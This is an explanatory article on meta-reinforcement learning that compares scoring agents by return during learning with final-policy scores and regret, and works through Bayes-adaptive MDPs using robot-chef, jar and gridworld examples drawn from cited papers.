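# Meta-Reinforcement Learning Scored on Return During Learning

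## What does it mean to score an agent while it is still learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. It can work very well but is usually very slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the systems that had mastered Atari video games needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play per game, while a human player needed about two hours. They attributed most of the difference to the lack of a good prior, as each system learned every game from scratch.

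Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks beforehand so that it can learn a new one in a handful of attempts. A lenient way to score the agent is to let it practise on the new task for a while and measure only its performance at the end. A stricter way is to add up all the reward it receives from its first action, mistakes included, and average that total over many new tasks. The stricter score is called return during learning, or online return.

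### One kitchen, then many

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) explains the field with the example of a robot chef arriving in a stranger's home. The robot may already cook well, but the layout is new and the pots could be in any cabinet.

Researchers describe a kitchen like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (where the robot stands, what it holds) and a set of actions (move, open a cabinet, lift a pot). It also has a probability for each next state after an action, a rule for the reward, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the robot's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the reset. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount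 factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more.

Suppose an agent cooks one dinner per episode. It earns 10 points for serving the dinner and loses 1 for each cabinet it opens, and the only pot is always kept in the same one of four cabinets. In a single kitchen, ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually find the policy that goes straight to the right cabinet and earns 9 points per episode. In another kitchen, where the pot is kept in a different cabinet, the same policy opens the wrong one.

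Each kitchen is one task, and the task distribution, written p(M), consists of all the kitchens the robot might be placed in and their probabilities. In most research, tasks share their states and actions but differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting states. Here they differ only in which of four equally likely cabinets holds the pot, and the robot can't tell which one from what it sees on arrival. Meta-training is the long practice phase over many kitchens drawn from p(M), and meta-testing is the later evaluation on newly drawn kitchens. We need to be able to sample from p(M), but we don't need to write down its probabilities.

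It would be simpler to train the robot in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the next, but Beck and colleagues object that this training takes no account of the fine-tuning that will follow. Meta-training does, though it needs far more data than ordinary training, and the resulting learner may do badly on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Meta-training makes sense when new tasks come up often, or when clumsy learning on the real task is expensive or dangerous.

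### The slow loop and the fast loop

A reinforcement learning algorithm can be viewed as a function that maps experience to a policy. People normally design that function by hand, but in meta-reinforcement learning a training process shapes it. Beck and colleagues write the function as $f_\theta$, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, called meta-parameters.

The inner loop runs $f_\theta$ on one task. The robot acts, $f_\theta$ turns its experience so far into a policy, the robot follows that policy, and the cycle repeats. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how much reward the robot earns, and adjusts θ to increase it. This happens only before deployment.

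In a common design for this kind of scoring, θ is the weights of a neural network with a memory. The inner loop changes only the contents of the memory, not the weights, which is why people call this in-context adaptation. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of the two speeds, using bandit problems in which the agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. The outer loop trained the network on 20,000 pairs of machines, with 100 pulls on each pair. The inner loop then had 100 pulls to work out a new pair, with the weights frozen. The network needs its own past actions and rewards as inputs to do this, and when Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

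### The test, step by step

The evaluation goes like this:

1. Draw a task from the distribution, one the agent did not train on.
2. Freeze the weights and empty the memory.
3. Start an episode. The agent chooses each action from the current state and everything in its memory, and the action, the reward and the new state go into the memory.
4. When the episode ends, put the environment back to a starting state. Keep the task's rules the same and keep the memory.
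5. Stop after a fixed number of episodes. All the episodes on one task together are the agent's lifetime.
6. Add up the reward from the whole lifetime, repeat with many other tasks, and take the average.

Step 4 matters most, because an agent whose memory emptied at every reset would have to relearn the kitchen each evening. In a lifetime of five dinners, a robot that opens cabinets one after another until it finds the pot needs 2.5 openings on average the first evening and earns 7.5 points. If it keeps its memory, it earns 9 on each of the other four evenings, for a total of 43.5, compared with 37.5 if its memory empties every night. An oracle, a policy that is given the pot's location in advance, gets 45.

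Duan and colleagues scored their bandit agents this way, by total reward averaged over 1,000 problems. With five machines, 100 pulls and win probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, random play earned 49.9 and their trained network 78.7. A player who knew the probabilities would always pull the best machine and average about 83.3. The network fell between four and five wins short of that because it started without this information. No learner could close the gap completely, since finding the best machine takes some pulls on the others.

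The procedure has carried over to language models almost unchanged. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a model play the same small game several times, with the transcript of earlier attempts as its memory. As is often the case in this literature, the lifetimes were short. Each had three episodes, mainly because the full history had to fit into a context window of about 32,000 tokens.

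### The objective in symbols

Beck and colleagues give a general formula that covers both the strict grade and the lenient one. With the episodes of a lifetime numbered from 0, it comes to this:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k)\;\Big|\; f_\theta, M\right]\right],\qquad G(\tau_k)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

- M is one task, and the outer expectation averages over tasks drawn from p(M).
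- The inner expectation averages over luck within a task: random outcomes, and random choices by the policy.
- τₖ is everything that happens in episode k, and G(τₖ) is its discounted return, with rₜ the reward at step t.
- H is the length of the lifetime, counted in episodes.
- K is the number of free exploration episodes at the start, whose reward does not count.

Return during learning is the case K=0. By contrast, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), whose inner loop is a gradient ascent step on the weights, has K=1 and H=2 in its simplest version. It uses one episode to gather data for the step and another to score the updated policy.

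In the kitchen example, setting K=1 excludes the first evening from the score. The robot that stops searching once it finds the pot, the robot that opens all four cabinets on the first evening regardless, and the oracle then all score 36 over the remaining four dinners. With K=0, they score 43.5, 42 and 45, respectively. The effect of K on the strategies that agents learn is a larger question, but these scores already show that excluding an episode hides the difference between a careful search and a wasteful one.

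Some authors instead report regret, which is the return an ideal policy for the task would earn minus the return the agent earned. In Lin and colleagues' definition, the ideal return is the number of episodes times the best possible return per episode. The ideal return does not depend on the agent, so lower regret on a given set of tasks means higher return during learning. The robot's regret is 45 − 43.5, or 1.5 points.

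Papers also discount reward differently. Beck and colleagues restart the discount with every episode, so the last episode counts as much as the first. Duan and colleagues discount across the whole lifetime without restarting. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one discount within an episode and a second between episodes. The default for the second is 0.6, which gives three successive attempts weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36. The paper also ends the lifetime at the first success, so the agent never repeats a task it has already solved. All of these scores sum reward from the first step, but they are calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly.

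Other evaluations leave out the learning period. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a test in which the agent adapts for K episodes, stops adapting, and is then scored on a further batch of episodes. Hoppmann and Scholz also complain that papers in the field often show their performance measures only in figures or captions and rarely define them mathematically, so someone comparing two results may have to search for which rewards each score includes.

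### What a high score takes

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) scored agents by the average return they achieve during learning. According to the paper, doing well on this measure requires "incorporating prior knowledge obtained in related tasks" and reasoning about task uncertainty when choosing actions. This reasoning lets the agent trade off exploration (finding out about the task) against exploitation (using what it has already found out to get reward).

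The kitchen example shows how much prior knowledge can add to the score. Suppose there are twenty places to look, counting drawers, shelves and the fridge, but in every home the pot is in one of the same four cabinets. A robot that learned this in meta-training earns 43.5 on average over five dinners, as before. A robot that didn't, and searches all twenty places in random order, needs an average of 10.5 openings on the first evening and finishes with 35.5. It still learns where the pot is, but its score is lower because the extra openings on the first evening count against it.

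Now suppose the robot is uncertain where the proper pot is. The first cabinet holds a saucepan, which makes a dinner worth 9 points instead of 10, and the pot is in one of the other three. Finding it takes two more openings on average and adds one point to every dinner from tonight on. If tonight's dinner is the only one left, searching loses a point on average, so the robot should cook with the saucepan. With five dinners left, searching gains three points on average. The right action depends on what the robot has not yet seen and on how much of the lifetime remains. Zintgraf and colleagues also stress the role of the remaining lifetime. The Bayes-optimal policy makes all such choices as well as possible for a given task distribution and lifetime. It conditions its actions on a belief, which assigns a probability to each task the agent might be in.

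The agent gains its prior knowledge during meta-training, where mistakes don't affect its score. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of exploration. Task exploration is what the agent does at test time to find out which task it is in, and any reward it loses by doing so lowers its score. Meta-exploration is trying different ways to explore during meta-training, when the reward collected doesn't matter.

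### Where the setup came from, and a warning about words

The idea of learning to learn is older than deep learning. Wang and colleagues trace it through work from the 1990s and credit a key step to Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), who trained a recurrent network, one with an internal memory, on a series of related prediction problems. With each new question, the network also received the correct answer to the previous one. After training, it improved on new problems while its weights stayed fixed.

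In November 2016 two groups, Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues, applied this to reinforcement learning, with past actions and rewards in place of the correct answers. Duan and colleagues titled their paper RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The six steps above describe their formulation, in which the agent plays several episodes in one fixed MDP, its memory persists between episodes but not between tasks, and the objective sums reward over all the episodes.

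The two papers also use "trial" and "episode" in opposite ways, and usage still varies. Duan and colleagues call the agent's whole time on one task a trial, which consists of episodes, while Wang and colleagues call it an episode, which consists of trials (single pulls in the slot-machine experiments). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, deliberately reversed Duan and colleagues' usage so that "trial" would match its meaning in research on human behaviour.

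| Source | One run, from start to reset | Whole stay on one task | Symbol for number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial | n |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode | none |
| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode | k |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | lifetime or trial | H |
| Jiang and colleagues | episode | trial | N |
| Lin and colleagues | episode | interaction trace | T |

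The notation also varies between papers. Beck and colleagues use H for the number of episodes, while Lin and colleagues and the VariBAD paper use it for the number of steps within an episode. Whatever term a paper uses, a lifetime ends when the agent's memory is emptied, so a reader who is unsure can look for that point.

The term "zero-shot" can mislead. *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, 2025) uses it for the K=0 setting, because the agent gets zero unscored episodes. Elsewhere it usually means running a trained policy in a new environment with no further training there.

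## Why count the reward earned before the agent has learned the task?

Return during learning is one of several ways to score an agent on a task. Researchers also use the reward earned after K unscored episodes, the reward of the last episode alone, and regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of an oracle's. An agent can rank first on one score and last on another. Which score makes sense depends mostly on who bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

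### A safe dinner and two unlabelled jars

Suppose the robot chef can always serve a plain dinner worth 0.6 points. The kitchen also has two unlabelled jars. Using one makes a dinner worth 1 point, while using the other spoils the food and loses L points. Each jar is equally likely to be the good one, and cooking with either shows which is which. The robot will cook H dinners in this home, and each dinner is one episode.

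A robot that tries a jar on the first evening expects 0.5 − 0.5L points from that dinner. It then knows the good jar and earns 1 point on each of the other H−1 evenings. A robot that sticks to the plain dinner earns 0.6H. Trying a jar is better when

$$0.5-0.5L+(H-1)\;>\;0.6H,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad H>1.25\,(1+L).$$

If the bad jar only wastes a dinner (L=0), trying a jar is better than leaving the jars alone from H=2 evenings onward. At H=2, it earns 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.2. If the bad jar makes the household ill (L=5), trying one is better only from H=8, where the averages are 5 and 4.8. At H=7 they are 4 and 4.2, so the robot should leave the jars alone all week. Delaying the experiment doesn't help, because each evening of delay replaces a 1-point dinner with a 0.6-point one.

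If the score excludes the first dinner (K=1), trying a jar earns H−1 points and staying safe earns 0.6(H−1). L no longer affects the comparison, so the robot scores higher by trying a jar, whether the bad one wastes a meal or poisons the family.

Beck and colleagues say that exploring is always optimal in the first K episodes, and that how much to explore afterwards depends on how many scored episodes remain. Adding a third jar to the example illustrates the second point. With one good jar and two bad ones, a free try hits a bad jar two times in three. The robot is then left with two jars at even odds, which is the original problem with H−1 dinners, all scored. At L=5, it should keep searching only if at least eight dinners remain.

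Researchers build the same break-even point into test environments. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) uses a dark gridworld with rewards at hidden locations. In the harder version, these rewards range evenly from −4 to 2, so an agent loses 1 point on average when it steps on a new location. Only a third of the locations are worth returning to, and those give 1 point on average, so each location explored adds an average of a third of a point per later episode. The agent needs more than three later episodes to more than make up for the initial loss.

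### Four scores for three robots

The table gives the average scores of three robots over five dinners with L=5. The first always stays safe. The second tries one jar and then uses the good one. The third tries both jars before using the good one, although the first try is enough to identify it.

| Scoring rule | Stays safe | Tries one jar | Tries both jars | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward over the whole lifetime | 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
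| Reward after one free episode | 2.4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward of the last episode | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Staying safe scores best on both lifetime reward and regret. With one free episode, the robot that tries one jar moves from second place to first and ties with the oracle. Under the last-episode rule, that robot gets the same score as the one that tries both jars, even though trying both is certain to make the household ill. A robot that needed four evenings to find the good jar would also get full marks under this rule.

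Lifetime reward has a weakness too. The agent that earns the most reward over five dinners has learned nothing about the kitchen, and we can't tell from its score what it would do with fifty. So a high return during learning is evidence of skilful exploration only on tasks where exploring gains more reward than it loses.

### What regret adds

Average regret ranks agents the same way as average lifetime reward, but it also shows how the shortfall grows. The robot that tries one jar has an expected regret of 0.5(1+L), which is 3 points at L=5 no matter how many evenings it stays. For the robot that stays safe, expected regret grows by 0.4 points every evening.

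Theorists use this growth rate to ask whether meta-training helps at all. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) assumes perfect training, so the agent knows every possible task in full and only has to find out which one it faces. In the worst case, an ordinary reinforcement learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and knowing the set of tasks barely improves on this in general. But if any two tasks can be told apart at some reachable state and action, the agent can identify its task first and then follow the best policy for it, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

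Regret can be misleading because the lowest regret a learner can reach is usually above zero. With L=5 and eight dinners, no robot can average a regret below 3, so an average regret of 3 is perfect even though it looks mediocre.

"Regret" may refer to an average over tasks or to the worst task. Mutti and Tamar use the worst task, and they note that the algorithm with the lowest regret in this sense is generally not the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose the left-hand jar is the good one in nine homes out of ten, again with L=5 and eight dinners. A robot that always tries the left jar first has a regret of 0 in nine homes and 6 in the tenth, for an average of 0.6. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 3 in every home. The coin-tossing robot does better in the worst case, but return during learning is averaged over the task distribution, so it favours the left-first robot.

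### Who pays for the mistakes

The choice between these scores is older than meta-reinforcement learning. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients need a cure, so every wrong treatment counts. A company comparing formulas for a skin cream can test them before selling anything, so only the quality of the final product matters. They call the total shortfall over the trial "cumulative regret" and the shortfall of the final choice "simple regret".

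When an agent practises in a simulator, there is often no reason to count its early mistakes. Bubeck and colleagues mention a Go-playing program that simulates many continuations before it chooses a move. Simulating a terrible move takes as much computer time as simulating a good one, so there is no reason to penalise the program for looking at terrible moves. Early mistakes matter more in a classroom, because the pupils who sit through a tutoring program's failed explanations are the pupils it is supposed to teach.

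Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to evaluate a cleaning robot. The first is to train it and then test how well it cleans a messy home. The second is to measure how clean the home stays throughout the robot's learning. They regard the second as the right target for a robot that operates continually in a changing home. In their view, people need the first because learning takes many attempts and nobody is around to reset the room between them. They add that a robot meta-trained to learn in a few attempts might avoid this problem, since a person could reasonably reset the room a few times. If so, meta-training removes much of the usual reason for ignoring early mistakes.

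An agent trained with episodes whose reward isn't counted also has no reason to avoid damage during them. Norman and Clune acknowledge this problem in their own method, which trains one policy purely to explore. They describe a chef robot that tries a new recipe and endangers people or damages the kitchen, despite receiving negative rewards for it. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the exploration policy's training, which amounts to counting part of the early reward.

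### Do rankings change in real experiments?

Sharma and colleagues scored the same algorithms on simulated robots by their final policy and by the reward they collected during training. These were ordinary reinforcement learners, each learning a single task, but the comparison also applies to meta-reinforcement learning. In one task, a gripper has to move a mug to whichever of four spots a coaster marks, with very few resets. A standard algorithm finished with the worst policy, scoring 0.32 out of 1, while three algorithms designed for learning without resets scored between 0.94 and 0.98. But the standard algorithm collected the most reward during training, averaging 0.012 per step, compared with 0.009, 0.005 and 0.001 for the other three.

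Sharma and colleagues explain that the standard algorithm has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, while the others have an explicit incentive to explore. Averaged over five runs, the standard algorithm leads the runner-up by less than its own standard error, so its first place is uncertain. Its rise from a distant last place to at least level with the best is much clearer. The two scores don't always conflict. In a door-closing task, one of the specialised algorithms collected the most reward during training and also finished with a nearly perfect policy.

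For bandits, Bubeck and colleagues proved that some conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that a strategy's expected cumulative regret after n pulls stays below a constant times some function ε(n) on every problem with win-or-lose rewards. Take any three or more machines whose win rates are all different and below 1. Then the machines can be ordered so that the expected simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

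where Δ is the gap between the two best win rates and D is a constant. The smaller the cumulative regret, the larger this floor on the simple regret.

A strategy with low cumulative regret soon stops pulling machines that look bad. If the best machine starts with a run of losses, the strategy has too little data on it to notice the error. Good strategies for cumulative regret have an ε(n) of ln n, so their final choice improves only as a power of n. Pulling every machine equally often makes the final choice improve exponentially fast, but it involves many losing pulls. These rates apply when n is large. With a moderate number of pulls, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies built for low cumulative regret can also make the better final choice. Meta-reinforcement learning usually works with short lifetimes, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent with a high return during learning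 will end up with a poor policy.

### "Only the final policy matters"

Poor performance during learning can be acceptable if it leads to a good policy and the testing comes before anyone depends on the results, as with the skin cream. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) defends its use of the final-policy score on these grounds, since many applications have a fixed experimental period.

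The same paper gives a less obvious reason not to count early reward, which is that doing so can discourage useful practice when an agent chooses which situations to practise in. If every mistake counted, the paper's learner could pick one easy situation, learn a good action for it and stay there. Its cumulative regret would be low, but it would know nothing about the other situations.

The objection also holds when the lifetime is very long. With L=5 and a thousand dinners, the robot that tries one jar averages 997 points out of a possible 1,000, so its first evening hardly matters. Sharma and colleagues' paper defines its lifetime measure as the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity, and any finite loss during learning vanishes from that average. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, makes the related argument that average-reward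 scores can obscure meaningful differences between agents. It suggests alternatives such as deviation regret, which evaluates an agent on the situations it actually encounters.

With eight dinners, the same robot averages 5 points out of 8, over a third less than the oracle, because it has to learn the task. The objection is weakest when an agent spends a short time on each of many new tasks, which is what agents are usually meta-trained to do.

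Another objection is that early reward can be a bad thing to train on. Norman and Clune tested this with slot machines, one of which always paid 0.5 per pull. The others averaged 0 as a group, but the best of them usually paid more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL², the recurrent agent of Duan and colleagues, learned to pull only the safe machine, earning exactly 50 over 100 pulls. The five runs averaged 56.1, while Norman and Clune's method averaged 127.7. When the safe machine paid 0 instead, RL² did well.

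The jars show how an agent can get stuck like this. Suppose L=5, there are eight dinners, and a half-trained robot finds the good jar but remembers to use it on only a fraction q of the remaining seven evenings, serving the plain dinner on the others. Its expected total is 2.2 + 2.8q, which beats the 4.8 points from serving the plain dinner every evening only if q is above 0.93. Until the robot is that reliable, training on lifetime reward teaches it to avoid the jars, so it gets no practice in using them.

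This is a good argument against training directly on early reward, but not against scoring agents on it. Norman and Clune still score their agents on cumulative reward. They train separate policies for exploring and exploiting, then choose the combination that earns the most over the whole lifetime.

### Papers that report something else

Many papers in the field leave the first attempts out of the score. Chu and Wang (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering*, give the agent N+1 episodes on each task, reserve the first for exploration and count only the other N. They cite four earlier papers that do the same. *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows a few exploration episodes and then scores only the final episode. Peng, Zhu and Jiao (2021), in *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant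 Adaptation*, count only the return that the agent's policy earns after a set number of practice runs. One of their baselines is RL², whose own objective counts the practice runs too.

Zintgraf and colleagues call this setting "few-episode learning", as opposed to "online adaptation", where performance counts from the first step. Scores from the two settings measure different things even when the tasks are identical. In the table above, the robot that tries one jar scores 4 after a free episode, and it would score 4 whether the penalty for the bad jar was 0 points or 500.

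A training reward can also look like a running total but count only the last episode. In *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language agents, the reward for each episode is its improvement on the episode before. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the reward of the last episode. A robot that earns −5 for picking the bad jar and then +1 for each of four good dinners gets training rewards of −5, +6, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of 1. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), also a method for language agents, counts every episode by default but lets the developer set the reward of chosen exploration episodes to zero during training.

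Discounting between episodes has the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues note that a small discount factor favours early episodes and rapid exploitation, and the effect is large at their default of 0.6. In the jar example, that discount makes an endless run of plain dinners worth 1.5 points and an endless run that starts with trying a jar worth 2 − 0.5L. Trying a jar is then better only if L, the loss from a bad jar, is below 1. If a bad jar loses 5 points, a robot scored this way should never open either jar, even if it will cook in that kitchen forever.

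## What is the best an agent could do under this score?

In the kitchen with four cabinets, the robot that searches until it finds the pot and then remembers its location averages 43.5 points over five dinners, compared with the oracle's 45. No robot that has to find the pot itself can average a higher return during learning than 43.5, so this robot's policy is Bayes-optimal.

The standard general method for finding such a policy for other task distributions converts the problem of acting in an unknown task into the problem of acting in one larger task whose rules are fully known. Researchers call the larger task a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Zintgraf and colleagues cite Martin (1967) and Duff and Barto (2002) for this method.

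### Updating a belief

Before its first action the agent knows only the task distribution, so its starting belief b₀ is p(M). In the kitchen, that is a probability of 1/4 for each cabinet. After every step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(M)=\frac{P(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t,M)\;b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'}P(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t,M')\;b_t(M')}$$

The numerator is the old probability of task M multiplied by how likely the latest observation was in that task. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

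If the robot opens the first cabinet and finds it empty, that observation was impossible in one task and certain in the other three, so the belief moves to 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Weaker evidence changes the belief less. Suppose the robot can shake a cabinet before opening it, and the cabinet rattles 80% of the time if the pot is inside and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the first cabinet rattles, the probability that the pot is there rises from 1/4 to 4/7, and the probability for each of the other three falls to 1/7.

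### One larger task

Each state of the BAMDP is a pair (s, b), called a hyper-state, where s is the ordinary state and b is the current belief. For example, a robot standing in front of the third cabinet may have no idea where the pot is, or it may have already ruled out the other three cabinets. The ordinary state is the same in both cases, but the hyper-states differ, and the robot should act differently.

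Rewards and transitions in the BAMDP are averages under the belief:

$$R^+(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}\big[R_M(s,a)\big],\qquad P^+(s'\mid s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}\big[P_M(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

After each transition, Bayes' rule determines the agent's new belief. In the example of the two unlabelled jars, where the bad jar loses 5 points, cooking with the left jar has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Half the time the agent then becomes certain that the left jar is good, and half the time that the right one is.

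These rules contain nothing unknown. The agent's ignorance is now part of the state, so the best policy for the BAMDP is simply the one with the highest expected return. That policy is also the best one for return during learning. Beck and colleagues note that the BAMDP's objective is exactly the meta-reinforcement learning objective with K=0, and the reason takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\Big|\,M\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{E}[r_t\mid \tau_{:t},a_t]\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)\Big]$$

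The left side is the average score over tasks drawn from p(M), and τ_{:t} is everything the agent has seen up to step t. The middle expression replaces each reward with its expected value given τ_{:t}, which leaves the average unchanged. That expected value depends on the past only through the state and the belief, so it equals R⁺. For the two sides to be equal, the sum must run over the whole lifetime and both sides must discount in the same way. Setting R⁺ to zero during the first K episodes gives the version with free exploration.

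Of the two requirements for a high score, prior knowledge is represented by the initial belief b₀. A robot that learned in meta-training that the pot is always in one of four cabinets starts by giving each of those four a probability of 1/4, while a robot that didn't learn this gives each of the twenty cabinets 1/20. The other requirement, reasoning about uncertainty, means that the policy takes the current belief b as an input at every step.

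### When information is worth its price

With n steps left, the value of a hyper-state under the best policy is

$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{R^+(s,b,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(s',b')\big]\Big\}$$

The formula has no separate reward for gathering information. An informative action leads, on average, to a better belief b', which raises the score only if the agent can use it to earn more reward in the remaining n−1 steps.

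This is why the break-even point for the jars was eight dinners. Trying a jar tonight has an expected reward of −2, which is 2.6 points less than the 0.6 from a plain dinner, and knowing the good jar adds only 0.4 points to each later dinner. With fewer than eight dinners left, the Bayes-optimal robot chooses the plain dinner and doesn't find out which jar is good.

An optimal agent also ignores facts that wouldn't change its behaviour. A robot chef gains nothing by studying the decorations on the wall. When the agent can gather useful facts with little delay, it does so while working on the task. Beck and colleagues suggest that a robot chef might look for utensils while a pot of water boils, whereas a robot whose exploration episodes aren't scored would search every drawer first. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing car that brakes a few times in its first episode to find out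 how slippery the track is, although this makes the first race slower.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out the break-even point for a simple pair of slot machines. One machine always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ, drawn for each task from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and each pull adds noise with standard deviation σₗ. The best plan is to pull the risky machine n times and then stay with whichever machine looks better for the rest of the T pulls. The best n maximises

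$$-n+\mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\;\mu\;p(\hat\mu>0)\big]$$

where p(μ̂>0) is the probability that the agent's estimate of μ comes out positive. The first term is the price of exploring, as each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is what the remaining pulls earn if the agent ends up choosing the risky machine.

With σₚ=1 and no noise, a single pull reveals μ. The risky machine is better in only 16% of tasks, but one trial pull still raises the expected return if the lifetime is at least 14 pulls. With more noise the agent needs more pulls to learn, and beyond a certain ratio of σₗ to σₚ the best n drops to zero. It may therefore be best not to learn either because the risky machine is almost never better, or because it is often better but takes too long to recognise. Lange and Sprekeler found that the region where learning is worthwhile grows with T.

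### A hidden goal on a grid

Zintgraf and colleagues compared exploration strategies on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is in some other cell that it can't see. Every cell is equally likely except those around the start. If that rules out the 2 by 2 block in the corner, 21 candidates remain. On each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and it gets −0.1 on an ordinary cell and +1 on the goal, again and again if it stays there. After 15 steps it goes back to the corner, and the goal stays where it was. The training lifetime was four episodes, or 60 steps. (Zintgraf and colleagues printed this product as 45 in an early version of the paper and corrected it in the journal version.)

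The oracle walks straight to the goal and stays there. Over the 21 possible goals, this earns about 11.1 points per episode.

The Bayes-optimal agent visits the candidate cells without stepping on any cell twice, and stops when it gets the reward. Its first step can only reach a cell that never holds the goal, so it can check at most 14 candidates in the first episode. A route that covers 14 candidates averages 4.0 points in that episode, the most any agent can average without advance information about the goal's location. After that, the agent usually knows where the goal is and walks straight to it.

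Zintgraf and colleagues report that this agent matches the oracle from the second episode. The match can't be exact, because in seven of the 21 tasks the agent hasn't found the goal by the end of the first episode. But if the sweep leaves the seven unvisited cells close together near the start, the agent can check them all within eight steps of the second episode, and its average is only about 0.4 points below the oracle's. Over four episodes it earns roughly 37 points, compared with the oracle's 44, and nearly all of the difference comes from the first episode.

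### Why posterior sampling wastes steps

Posterior sampling is a popular shortcut. At the start of each episode the agent draws one task at random from its belief, follows the best policy for that task until the episode ends, and then updates its belief. The agent never has to plan over hyper-states, because in each episode it solves an ordinary MDP. On the grid it needed about six episodes to match the oracle.

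One reason is that the agent commits to its guess. It picks a cell, takes the shortest route there and stays even if no reward appears, since staying is right if the guess is correct. A route to a cell d steps away passes at most d−1 candidates. Averaged over the 21 cells, that is fewer than four candidates in the first episode, compared with 14 for the sweep. The next episode begins back in the corner, and the new route often crosses cells the agent has already ruled out.

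Beck and colleagues describe the same waste in a robot looking for a stove along a curved counter. The best search follows the counter and, after a reset, resumes where it left off. A posterior-sampling robot walks to one spot on the counter, returns, and walks to another.

The other reason is that an agent that always acts as if it knew the task has no reason to gather information about it. Suppose a note on the fridge gives the pot's location, and reading it loses the robot 1 point, the same as opening a cabinet. Reading the note and then opening the right cabinet loses 2 points on the first evening, while searching loses 2.5 on average, so the Bayes-optimal robot reads the note. The posterior-sampling robot never reads it, however long it stays, because whichever of the four tasks it samples, it acts as if it already knows where the pot is.

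### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The gridworld is small enough for people to see the best strategy. Zintgraf and colleagues list three obstacles to computing the best strategy in general. We usually don't know how to parameterize the possible rewards and dynamics. Even if we do, the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over every possible task, which for continuous parameters becomes an integral that is often intractable. And even with a perfect belief, planning over hyper-states usually takes too much computation.

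The planning problem is large even on the grid. A belief there amounts to a list of the cells that might still hold the goal. With 21 candidate cells there are about 2 million such lists, and combining them with the agent's 25 positions gives some 52 million hyper-states. Many of them can never arise, but the total doubles with every candidate cell we add.

Some problems avoid this growth because a few numbers can summarize the whole history. With two slot machines that either win or lose, the agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each. Twenty pulls can produce about a trillion different histories, but at most 10,626 combinations of counts. For bandits like this, the Gittins index gives the best action in polynomial time, so they are a good test of whether trained agents reach the optimum.

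### Do trained agents reach it?

In theory, meta-training should produce the Bayes-optimal policy, because it estimates the average score over sampled tasks and increases it, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average score. Nobody has to program in Bayes' rule, provided the network's memory can hold the information that a belief about the task would contain.

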